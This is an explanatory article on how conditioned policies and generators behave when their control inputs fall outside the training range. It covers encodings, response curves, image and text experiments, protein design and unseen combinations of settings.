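# How conditioned policies behave with control settings not seen in training

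## What a conditioned policy is and what counts as leaving its training range

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. A walking robot's policy turns joint angles and speeds into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next word. A conditioned policy takes an extra input, called the condition or control input, that specifies what kind of behaviour or output someone wants. This input may be a target score, a destination, a level of effort or the strength of an attribute such as formality.

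The main appeal of a conditioned policy is that one trained model can replace a whole family of models. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single treatment policy for simulated patients that a user can set to be more conservative or more aggressive. But training covers only some settings, while the input accepts any number. If training covered 0 to 10 and a user enters 30, the model will still produce an output.

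### How the condition enters training

The notation π(a | s, c) means the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s under condition c. The training data is usually a set of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one run, or episode: a situation, the action taken, the reward that followed, the next situation, and so on to the end. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the return-to-go at any moment is the sum of the rewards still to come.

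A conditioned policy needs no special mechanism to handle its condition, because the network receives it as a few extra input numbers. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) combine the state, goal and deadline into one longer state.

The labels often come from hindsight. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, take logged runs, look at what each run went on to achieve, and attach that outcome to the actions that preceded it. A run that happened to end at the door becomes a demonstration of how to reach the door, whatever the robot was supposed to be doing at the time. This gives a pile of triples (s, a, c), and training looks for the policy that maximises

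Σ log π(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over all the recorded triples. In words: make the recorded action likely, given the situation and the outcome that followed. Image generators and language models often use other objectives, but those too are averages over the conditions that training happened to include.

Choosing c at test time is a separate step from fitting the policy. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) writes this step as a function that supplies the desired return only after the policy is fitted.

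### What the objective leaves open

Suppose the triples contain values of c from 0 to 10. The sum then has no term with c = 12, so two policies that agree on every recorded triple get the same score, even if one sprints and the other falls over at c = 12. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about returns far above any in the data, where the training objective does not constrain what the policy does.

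The same weights serve every condition, so fitting them to the range from 0 to 10 also determines what the policy does at 12, and its behaviour there is not random. That behaviour depends on the architecture, on how the network receives the number, and on details of the training procedure that nobody chose with 12 in mind.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small feedforward network and a transformer on the same logged walking data. On the dataset with mostly low-return runs, the feedforward network's performance dropped quickly once the requested return went too high, while the transformer's held up. The random seed alone can also change how a model behaves outside its training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained ten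 copies of an image generator, differing only in their seeds, to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315°. All ten were perfect on trained angles, so their training scores could not show which would fail on others. Outside the trained range, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three collapsed near 0°, the angle farthest from the data, with errors above 30°.

How far apart can two equally good models drift? The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a general bound. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same answer at some well-covered point x*, and suppose their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Moving from x* to a new point x, each model's answer can change by at most its slope limit times the distance. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so

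|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − x*|.

If both slope limits are 1 and the models agree at 10, they can differ by up to 4 at a request of 12 and by up to 40 at a request of 30. These are upper bounds, and the two models may well agree far from the data. But the data cannot show whether they will, and if both models fit equally well, fit cannot be used to choose between them.

### Between, beyond and in combination

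Control settings can be "outside the data" in several ways, which a grid helps to distinguish. Suppose a writing model has two dials, with formality along the bottom of the grid and length up the side, each marked in whole numbers from 0 to 10. To keep training costs down, its developers ran formality through all its values with length at 0, then length through all its values with formality at 0. The trained cells form an L along the bottom and left edges of the grid. These cells are the training range, which is the set of condition values and combinations of values that occurred in training.

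Now make some requests, writing formality first:

- (5.5, 0) is interpolation, because 5.5 lies between trained values but was not itself trained.
- (12, 0) is extrapolation, because 12 lies beyond the largest trained value.
- (3, 3) is an unseen combination. Each 3 occurred in training, but never together with the other.
- (10, 10) is a corner, a combination in which several conditions are at or near their extremes at once.

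Training can include corner settings, as it did here with (10, 0). The far corner, where both dials are at maximum, is the worrying one because it is the setting farthest from any trained cell and the natural choice for a user who wants the most of everything.

Sethi and colleagues use much the same scheme. Their image model learns to draw circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, so a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation and 25 tests extrapolation. When there are two controls, they also distinguish requests with one value out of range from requests with both out of range. Interpolation can't be tested for some controls. Their model for counting objects trained on every whole number from 2 to 7, and shapes such as squares and triangles have no values between them.

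Testing whether a request lies in the convex hull of the trained points is stricter than checking each control against its own minimum and maximum. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the trained points. For one control, it is the interval from the minimum to the maximum. For two, it is the polygon a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. The hull of the L-shaped grid is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a request inside the grid falls inside the hull only if its two settings add up to 10 or less. The request (3, 3) is inside the hull, but (8, 8) is outside it and far from the data, even though each setting is within its own range.

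This happens with real data too. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. Their data include many autocracies as well as Canada's actual characteristics, but the combination falls outside the hull because no autocracy in the data is similar enough to Canada in other respects.

Terminology is not entirely settled. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "combinatorial interpolation" for new pairings of familiar values that lie inside the hull. In its example, an agent is trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The survey counts friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 as combinatorial interpolation. This looks like a slip by its own definition, since the two values add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in the hull of the training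 settings. "Unseen combination" avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the values ever occurred together.

A point can be inside the hull and still be far from any training data. If training covered only 0 and 10, for example, then 5 is inside the hull but five units from any data, which is why King and Zeng suggest measuring distance as well. The hull also becomes less informative when there are many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a result for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly eleven trillion at d = 100. Image models routinely work well on pictures outside the hull of their training set, so being outside does not by itself predict failure.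 The hull is a sensible check for two or three numeric dials, but it is of little use when the condition is a sentence or a picture.

### Unseen requests and impossible ones

Suppose a game's maximum score is 100, and the best recorded run scored 60. A good enough policy could meet a request for 80, even though no recorded run scored that high, but no policy could meet a request for 150, however well it generalises.

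Pei and colleagues define a target as feasible at a given moment if it equals the expected long-run return of some action, or if there are actions with expected returns arbitrarily close to it. They count only actions whose value can be reliably estimated. The feasible set can have gaps. For example, if the only two actions are worth 20 and 50, a target of 35 is not feasible.

Feasibility also depends on the situation, so a familiar request can be impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025) uses a text world where "grasp rabbit" is an ordinary goal but is impossible when there is no rabbit in the room. Other goals, such as growing a desk, are impossible wherever the agent is. About 80% of the goals in that world are impossible. Feasibility can depend on the time allowed, too. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) counts a target as feasible within a given number of steps only if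 the policy has some chance of reaching it by then.

The distinction affects how to interpret a missed target. If the highest possible score is 100, a policy that scores 60 when asked for 80 may have failed to generalise, but one that scores 100 when asked for 150 has done as well as possible. When a request is impossible, it is more useful to look at what the policy does instead.

### Trained conditions and later knobs

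The controls so far, such as returns, goals and effort numbers, were all inputs during training. So were the preference weights in *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which puts the weight on each objective at the front of a language model's prompt and trains on a finite set of weightings. For controls like these, "the training range" is the range of settings used in training, and developers can widen it by training on more settings.

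Other controls are added after training. Steering strength is the number that multiplies a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to make some trait stronger or weaker. Guidance scale is the factor that amplifies a diffusion model's response to its condition when it generates an image. The model did not learn to follow either control over a range of values. Each has one normal setting that leaves the trained model unchanged, 0 for steering strength and 1 for guidance scale.

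A knob added after training therefore has a training range of a single point, and every other setting is extrapolation, including the ones people use every day. Small changes may be harmless, but this has to be tested. The two kinds of control can also appear together. For example, a user might ask an image model for a familiar object, which is a condition within the training range, but set the guidance scale far above its range.

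### The response curve

The simplest way to see what a control does is to plot its response curve, which shows the model's actual result against the requested one. Each point should average many runs, since a single run can hit or miss its target by luck.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three ways the return achieved by a return-conditioned policy can vary with the return the user requests. In the ideal case, achieved return follows the request in a straight line. In the bad case, it follows the request up to about the best return in the data and then collapses. In the intermediate case, which they aim for in practice, it levels off and stays there however much more the user requests.

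Knobs added after training can give a fourth shape. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that most traits strengthened at first, peaked at low to moderate values and then weakened. Coherence, meaning whether the output is still sensible, readable text, fell throughout. The trait score alone is therefore often not enough, because it can rise while the text gets worse. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) also reports a scaling factor whose effect levelled off almost at once, like an on/off switch, but it measured the shift in the model's internal representations, not the text the model wrote.

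In a hypothetical example, a control is trained at every whole number from 0 to 10, and the model does exactly what it was asked at each of these values. Past 10, the collapsing model's output falls by three points for each unit increase in the setting, until it reaches 0. The rising-then-falling model's output matches the setting up to 15, then falls by half a point per unit.

| Shape of the curve | Request 5.5 | Request 12 | Request 30 |
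|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | 5.5 | 12 | 30 |
| Levels off at the nearest trained behaviour | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Collapses | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rises, then falls | 5.5 | 12 | 7.5 |

All four models look the same at 5.5, so a test inside the training range cannot distinguish them. At 12, the rising-then-falling model still looks ideal. Only the request for 30 distinguishes all four, and at that setting the rising-then-falling model delivers less than it would if asked for 10.

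The 5.5 column is also optimistic, because it assumes dense training data and a smooth model. Emmons and colleagues found that a policy trained on a mixture of medium and expert runs could match either level but not perform between them. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. If the environment cannot deliver a return above 10, the second row, rather than the top one, is the best that any model can do.

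## How a control number is encoded, and what generators do between and beyond trained values

Before a network can act on a request such as "length 12", its input layer must turn the 12 into a vector (a list of numbers). Developers can choose from several methods, called encodings. The encoding determines whether the vector for 12 is systematically related to the vectors for 10 and 11, so two encodings that work equally well on trained values can give very different results at a new one.

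### Four ways to encode a number

The simplest encoding is a lookup table with one learned vector per value. Training adjusts the vector for 3 whenever an example carries the label 3, and nothing links that vector to the ones for 2 and 4. The table therefore treats the values as unordered categories, which is fine for a condition like colour. But 5.5 has no vector unless someone rounds it, and 12, if it never appeared in training, has either no vector or one that still holds its random starting numbers.

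Sinusoidal features pass the number through waves of many frequencies. In the version that Sethi and colleagues tested in their image generator, a value v becomes the list of all

cos(ω_k v) and sin(ω_k v), with ω_k = 10000^(−k/128) and k = 0, 1, …, 127.

This encoding gives every number a vector, and numbers very close together get similar vectors, which should help between trained values. Going beyond the trained range is harder because the waves rise and then fall. For example, if training covers 5 to 20, the feature sin(0.1v), which appears at k = 32, climbs from 0.48 at v = 5 to 1 near v = 16, then falls to 0.91 at v = 20. At v = 30 it is 0.14, lower than anywhere in training. It also has the same value at 21.4 as at 10, so the network needs the other features to distinguish those two requests. The slowest waves rise steadily, but the very slowest changes by less than 0.002 between 5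 and 20, which gives the network little to learn from. Rotary encoding, which rotates a learned vector through the same set of angles, repeats in the same way.

A third option is to pass the raw number v through a linear layer, which computes Wv + b for learned vectors W and b. If W = (2, −1) and b = (0, 3), then 10 becomes (20, −7), 11 becomes (22, −8) and 12 becomes (24, −9). Each extra unit adds W to the vector. A value not seen in training still gives the later layers a new vector, but it lies on the same line as the vectors from training. Angles are usually fed in as their sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as raw numbers.

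Finally, a user can write the number as text, which is how some language models receive an effort setting. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each with its own learned vector. Depending on the tokenizer, "12" may be one token or the two tokens "1" and "2", so a new number can consist entirely of familiar tokens. But the model has to learn how tokens combine into a quantity, because the encoding itself doesn't represent "9" and "10" as close in value.

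### What theory predicts far from the data

Two older results suggest what a network might do with an input far outside its training data, and they point in different directions.

The first concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). With a single input v, each hidden unit computes max(0, wv + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. A weighted sum of such units is a chain of straight pieces, so past the last kink the output is a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that when two-layer ReLU networks are trained by gradient descent, their predictions quickly become linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. Such a network can only extrapolate targets that are almost linear in those directions. Suppose it learns v² on values from 0 to 10. The slope at the edge is about 20, so at v = 20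 the network would predict roughly 300 instead of 400. In the paper's experiments, networks extrapolated well across many training settings when the true relationship was linear.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied high-dimensional inputs such as images and found instead that predictions often drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. With squared error as the training loss, this guess is the average of the training targets. They observed the drift across eight datasets, with several loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. If the drift is predictable, developers can plan for it, and Kang and colleagues use it to make risk-sensitive decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

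These results suggest two ways a conditioned policy might respond to requests beyond the trained range. It might continue the trend, or it might return to average behaviour when the request is extreme, as if the user had not set the control. A single control number is closer to the low-dimensional case of the ReLU theorem, while a sentence or picture is closer to the inputs that Kang and colleagues studied. But neither result covers a complete conditioned generator.

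Normalisation layers in transformers are another reason to expect the effect of the control number to level off, because they rescale each vector to a standard size. If the condition v enters as Wv + b, the Wv term dominates when v is very large, and the rescaling removes its magnitude. Requests for 1,000 and 10,000 then produce almost the same vector.

### Sentences longer than any in training

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, ran an early test of these encodings on text. They trained models to write sentences with a requested number of words. The training sentences had at most 20 words, and the models were then asked for sentences of 21 to 30 words. A sentence counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested length.

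They tried a lookup table, sinusoidal features, the raw number, and the raw number copied many times to fill a longer vector. Each went into both a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The percentages of correct lengths were:

| Encoding | LSTM, up to 20 | LSTM, 21–30 | Transformer, up to 20 | Transformer, 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
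| Learned vector per value | 52.5 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 11.1 |
| Sinusoidal | 43.0 | 8.9 | 80.0 | 13.3 |
| Raw number | 95.5 | 93.3 | 81.0 | 62.2 |
| Raw number, repeated | 95.5 | 100.0 | 49.5 | 7.8 |

In the Transformer columns, three encodings scored within two percentage points of each other on trained lengths, but beyond 20 words one scored 62% and the other two scored 11% and 13%.

The LSTM's root-mean-square error was about 14 words with a lookup table and about six with sinusoidal features. A model that stopped near 20 words every time would also have an error of roughly six, but we can't confirm from an average that the LSTM did this. When the Transformer with the raw number was wrong, it was usually off by about a word.

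The raw number probably did so well partly because the model received two numbers at every step, the requested length and the length so far. With raw numbers, "stop when the difference reaches zero" is a simple rule that works at 25 words as well as at 15. With a lookup table, the network has to learn separately which pairs of vectors match, and training includes no pairs above 20. If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to controls that lack a running count.

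The advantage also did not hold in every test. In a second length experiment, on paraphrasing questions, the LSTM with the raw number again scored high beyond the trained range, at 94.9%. The Transformer with the raw number scored 1.1%, but it had reached only 14.7% on trained lengths. Lengths below the range were also harder. When Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained on 7 to 30 words and asked for fewer than 7, the LSTM's accuracy fell from near-perfect to 15% with the raw number and 55% with the repeated one.

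Sentiment was harder still. Models trained on restaurant and business reviews with one to three stars were asked to write reviews with four or five. No combination of network and encoding exceeded 20% accuracy, as measured by a classifier that was itself right only about 65% of the time. Writing a longer sentence doesn't require new vocabulary, but a glowing review needs words that may rarely occur in lukewarm ones. Even if the encoding represents a higher rating well, the model still needs to be able to produce text that matches it.

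### Circles, arrows and counts

Nobody outside the developer knows which sizes or angles appeared in a commercial image generator's training data, so Sethi and colleagues trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures they drew with a program. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each model had about 22 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. It had one control, a raw number passed through a linear layer and a small network.

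Simple image processing then measured what the model had drawn. A circle passed on size if it overlapped the correct circle by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. Position had to be within 2 pixels, rotation within 5°, and the count exactly right. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds (ten for rotation). The last three columns are percentages.

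| Control | Trained values | Tested beyond | Trained | Between | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 100 | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from centre on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside | 100 | 97.4 | 29.7 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the other 89 whole degrees | 100 | 100 | 68.0 |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100 | – | 52.5 |

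The models interpolated almost perfectly but extrapolated only a short distance. For large sizes, all three models succeeded up to radius 24, two at 25, one at 26 and none from 27 on. For small sizes, all three succeeded at radius 3 and one at radius 2, but at radius 1 the models drew nothing. Position accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained square to 11% at 5.8 pixels.

The limit on size moved with the training data. A model trained on radii 9 to 16 worked at radii from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32. These were single runs, but they make it unlikely that the limit arises because some sizes are hard to draw on a canvas this small.

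The 51.5% figure also depends on how far the tests went. The same design scored about 78% when test radii stopped at 25 instead of 30, so an extrapolation accuracy is hard to interpret without the distance tested. When Sethi and colleagues compared the controls at the same distance relative to the width of their training ranges, size extrapolated best. Every size model was perfect up to a sixth of the range width beyond the edge, where rotation averaged 68% and position 30%.

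The failures differed between controls. For large sizes, the models did better than a rule that always returns the nearest trained radius, so they were not just repeating their biggest circle, but their circles became more and more square. Position looked more like levelling off, because a request for a far corner usually produced a circle just outside the trained square, sometimes with a stray fragment. For counts, one model was usually right for 1, 8 and 9 but drew one to three objects when asked for none. Another got only the empty picture right. The same architecture and encoding can therefore produce different response curves for different controls.

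### Identical in training, different outside it

Rotation was the only control for which some models handled the whole untrained range. Its encoding helps because the network receives the sine and cosine of the angle, which place all angles on a circle. The untrained angles fall in the gap between 315° and 45°, so each is within 45° of a trained one. The models still have to extrapolate in the cosine, which never exceeded 0.71 in training and reaches 1 at 0°.

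The ten rotation models split into good, middling and collapsed groups. Their average errors on trained angles ranged only from 0.24° to 0.37°, but their accuracy on untrained angles ranged from 32% to 100%. The three collapsed models failed mainly within about 15° of 0°, where the one whose pictures the paper shows drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. Average accuracy was 46% for the middling models and 48% for the collapsed ones, so it did not separate the two groups, because a near miss and a blob both count as wrong. With three collapses out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, so a developer who trains one model and finds that it extrapolates well has learned little about whether other models trained the same way would too.

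Adding more training pictures did not improve accuracy. Sethi and colleagues increased the number from 10,000 to 80,000 while keeping the amount of training about the same. On a somewhat narrower test, size accuracy went from 77.6% to 80.4% and rotation accuracy from 81.2% to 64.2%, both within the normal variation between seeds. The extra pictures were more examples of the same values, so they added no information about radius 27.

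Denser coverage of the control did help. A model trained on only every thirtieth degree from 45° to 285° was 14.7% accurate beyond its trained range, compared with an average of 68% for the models trained on every degree. Its shorter range explains part of this gap, but even within 10° of the edge it scored 70.5%, against 99.2% for the others. Wide spacing can also make interpolation less accurate. Another model trained at 30° steps was almost exact on its trained angles but missed by an average of 10.6° halfway between them.

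In a model with about 306 million parameters, roughly fourteen times as many, average accuracy beyond the trained range rose from 52.5% to 72.1% for count and from 29.7% to 42.5% for position, with a large spread between seeds. Accuracy fell slightly for size and rotation, and one of the three larger rotation models also collapsed near 0°.

Real datasets often have far fewer control values than these synthetic ones. In *Generating Physically Plausible Parachute Dynamics with Deep Generative Modeling*, Yang, O'Farrell and Allen-Blanchette (2026) trained a generator on wind-tunnel recordings of a parachute at two wind speeds, 15 and 25 knots. At speeds in between, the generated parachute's average position shifted smoothly between the two trained cases. The trend continued from 10 to 12.5 knots and from 27.5 to 30 knots. This looks encouraging, but two training speeds cannot show whether the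 real trend is nonlinear. The paper also models real recordings of this type of parachute at 30 knots but does not compare the extrapolated motion with them.

### Changing the encoding

Sethi and colleagues also swapped the encoding while keeping the rest of the image model fixed. Beyond the trained range, the results in percent were:

| Encoding | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.5 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
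| Sinusoidal | 7.1 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Rotary | 9.9 | 38.1 | 36.3 |

This result agrees with the text experiment from five years earlier, which used a different kind of generator. On size, the sinusoidal model scored the same as a rule that always returns the nearest trained radius. That rule passes only one of the fourteen tests, because a circle of radius 20 is close enough to one of radius 21. The equal scores don't prove that the model was following the rule.

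Linear encoding is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Other design changes affected the results about as much, often improving one control while worsening another. When the condition adjusted the network's internal activations instead of entering as an extra token, the score for position rose from 29.7% to 61.5%, while the score for size fell from 51.5% to 31.0%. A U-Net, an older image architecture, scored 79.6% on count but only 11.2% on rotation, the same as always returning the nearest trained angle. Across all the designs, accuracy between trained values only weakly predicted accuracy beyond them.

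Performance on untrained values fell most when the number was put into words. In one run for each control, Sethi and colleagues replaced the number with a sentence stating it and used a fixed, pretrained text encoder to turn the sentence into a vector. The models for size and rotation still reached 100% on trained values, but interpolation for size fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and extrapolation fell to zero. For rotation, interpolation fell from 100% to 60.9%. The models had apparently learned what each sentence should produce, but not that the sentences described points on a scale.

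In *Att-Adapter*, Cho, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example of how encoding values as digits can go wrong. Att-Adapter is an add-on that lets a pretrained image generator accept numeric attributes, such as how open a person's eyes should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and received each attribute as a letter and a digit, so 0.64 became something like "Z6".

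Both methods worked inside the trained range. Outside it, the conversion to digits turned a request for −0.55 into "−5". The minus sign apparently had no effect, and the LoRA model drew eyes about as open as for 0.59. A request for 1.10 became "11", which the tokenizer split into two ones, and the eyes came out about as open as for 0.14. A request slightly above the maximum therefore produced a result close to the minimum, a pattern that none of the four response curves in the previous section shows.

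Att-Adapter, which takes the number directly, continued to open or close the eyes past both ends of the scale, but the only evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measured accuracy. Within the trained range, Att-Adapter made cars of the right relative size 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the digit-based model. The two systems differ in much more than their encoding, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from using the raw number.

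Large pretrained generators have a similar weakness with sizes described in words. Sethi and colleagues asked eight of them for red circles with diameters from 10% to 90% of the picture's width. If a model followed the request, each extra percentage point requested would add one point to the diameter it drew. The best model added 0.076 points, so its circle would widen by only about 6% of the picture's width from the smallest request to the largest. These models therefore barely have a response curve for size to extrapolate from. The experiment doesn't test extrapolation itself, because the models' training data is unknown.

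### Asking for more than the best example

We know what a circle of radius 25 looks like before a model draws one, but nobody knows in advance which sequence would produce a protein more stable than any on record. The model has to find a sequence better than all its examples, and someone has to recognise that it is better.

*Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, Madani and colleagues, 2021) presents GENhance, which uses an encoder to compress each sequence into a vector in which one number tracks the attribute. Training compares pairs of sequences and adjusts the encoder so that the better sequence gets the better number. To go beyond the training data, GENhance encodes an existing sequence, shifts that number slightly toward better values and decodes the result into a new sequence. It repeats this many times and picks the best candidates by the encoder's own score.

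GENhance was tested on variants of ACE2, the human protein that the virus behind COVID-19 binds to. The program FoldX calculated each variant's stability as a change in energy from the natural protein, where a lower value means a more stable variant. GENhance produced 250,000 sequences and ranked them. Of its top 100, 77 were more stable than the most stable training protein, compared with 3 for an ordinary generator with a separate ranking model.

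When every positive review was removed from the film-review training data, 21.4% of GENhance's top 1,000 outputs were strongly positive, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary generator. Adding back 200 mildly positive reviews, under 4% of the training set, raised GENhance's figure to 49.7%. However, the underlying language model had already been trained on plenty of other text, so the reviews were not its only source of positive language.

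All of these methods rely on a scorer, a model that predicts the attribute from the sequence, and the scorer has the same problem as the generator. A scorer trained on energies from −4 to 10 has never been trained to output −7. It may give proteins at −4 and −7 nearly the same score, so it can't reliably distinguish them. In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that their ACE2 scorer's output leveled off near the edge of the training range. For a second protein, the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, the correlation between predicted and true fitness was 0.82 on the training data and 0.34 on fitter variants beyond the training range. A scorer that was accurate beyond that range would largely solve the problem, since developers could use it to train the generator directly.

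Padmakumar and colleagues therefore trained an editor model to raise or lower a text's score slightly with each edit, rather than to reach a target such as a sentiment of 4.5 in one step. To build training examples, they masked part of a text and had a language model fill the gap. They kept only the pairs of original and refilled text whose scores differed slightly, and labelled each pair as an increase or a decrease. At test time the model edited its own output ten times in a row, and in one version they used the scorer to pick the best of five candidates at each step.

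The control now has only two settings, "increase" and "decrease", and both occurred in training. The text still leaves the training range, because after a few rounds the editor has to improve a review that is already more positive than any it trained on. The method works only if small improvements look much the same at 4.2 as at 3.2.

For sentiment, it often did. The training reviews had scores from 2 to 4. A model trained on the full scale scored the generated reviews, and the table gives the percentage that got past a target inside the training range (2.5 or 3.5) or outside it (1.5 or 4.5).

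| Method | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request for a score | 77.3 | 21.5 |
| GENhance, best of 50 | 90.8 | 38.7 |
| Ten rounds of random edits, scorer picks | 66.3 | 32.4 |
| Ten rounds of learned edits, no scorer | 94.7 | 37.6 |
| Ten rounds of learned edits, scorer picks | 92.1 | 61.0 |

The gap between 21.5% and 61.0% overstates the benefit of small steps. The direct model made only one attempt, without the scorer, and it trained on the same slightly different pairs, which included no large changes. Without the scorer, the comparison is 21.5% to 37.6%. Extra attempts also matter a lot, since GENhance rose to 55.0% when it chose from 100 candidates instead of 50. Still, learned edits beat random ones by a wide margin with the same number of candidates and the same scorer, so the editor had learned something that applied beyond the training range.

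On ACE2, the share of proteins below −5 was about 0.1% after two rounds of edits, 4% after five and 36% after ten. GENhance reached 16% on this test, which counts every protein produced, not only the 100 best. Even with repeated edits, only 10% of the proteins got below −6 and 2% below −7. The scorer helped a great deal here because the edits started from the natural protein at zero, well inside the range where the scorer was reliable.

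For the gene-therapy protein, the starting point was at the edge of the training range, so the scorer almost immediately had to score variants outside that range. It raised the share of improved variants only from 18.8% to 22.3%, and just 0.2% reached the highest target. Side effects also accumulate over small steps. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that their editor can change facts as well as tone, because the gap-filling model sometimes altered the meaning of the editor's training examples.

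## Combinations of settings that never occurred together in training

A generator with one control can train on most of the values its users will want. With several controls, training on most combinations soon becomes impossible, because k controls with n values each have n^k combinations. The writing model described earlier has two dials with eleven values each, and its L-shaped training set covers 21 of the 121 combinations. If the developers added four more dials and still varied only one at a time, they would cover 61 of 1,771,561. Even 100,000 training texts, each with a different combination, would cover less than 6%.

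Policies do especially badly at corners, where every dial is at its minimum or maximum. Six dials have 2^6 = 64 corners, and training on one dial at a time includes only seven of them. The corner with every dial at maximum differs from the nearest trained cell in five of its six settings. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in drug testing, where a laboratory may only have data for untreated cells and for each drug alone at a fixed dose. With 20 drugs, those data cover 21 of the more than one million possible combinations.

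### Missing pairings

Sethi and colleagues extended their image experiments to pairs of controls. They tested pairings that appeared in training, pairings that did not, and requests with one or both controls out of range.

For each pair of controls, they trained models on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the in-range pairings, adding a few where needed so that every value occurred at least once. They used six seeds for each setting. The table gives the percentage correct on the pairings left out of training, for whichever of the two controls did worse at 25% coverage.

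| Pair | Control scored | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour + position | Colour | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Colour + shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Position + size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Colour + count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Size + shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape + count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Position + shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
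| Position + rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |

All these models scored above 99% on the pairings they had trained on. The position and rotation model at 25% coverage still got the angle wrong in 94% of the unfamiliar pairings.

In this experiment, higher coverage also meant more pictures and longer training, so Sethi and colleagues ran a second one that varied coverage while keeping the number of pictures fixed. They used four shapes and eight colours, and spread 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 pairings. Covering more pairings raised accuracy, even though each pairing had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of the same pairings did not consistently raise accuracy.

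A third experiment tested how many pairings are enough by varying the number of shapes and colours while keeping the total near 15,000 pictures. When each shape had appeared with two colours on average, the models got about 40% of the missing pairings right. With four colours per shape the figure was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. If the results depend on the number of colours per shape, larger grids need a smaller share of their pairings, since six is 75% of eight colours but only 38% of sixteen. However, the experiment had only twelve settings, and the total number of trained pairings explained the results almost as well.

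Six is not a general threshold either. In the position and shape models at 50% coverage, shape accuracy on the missing pairings was only 54.6%, even though each shape had appeared at about ten different positions.

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on coverage in rendered scenes with several objects. They arranged pairs of values in ten-by-ten grids and removed whole diagonals from training, so each removal left every value with one fewer partner. They removed up to eight diagonals, which left each value with two partners, and the models got worse at recombining values as more diagonals were removed. Giving a sphere and a cube the right colours was easiest, combining a colour with a count was harder, and combining a colour with the angle between two spheres was hardest.

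Position was a much easier control in Sethi and colleagues' test than in Jeong and colleagues', which may explain why the colour and position row has the best scores in the table despite that last result. Sethi and colleagues asked for one object at fixed coordinates, while Jeong and colleagues asked for one object at a given angle from another, which could be anywhere in the picture.

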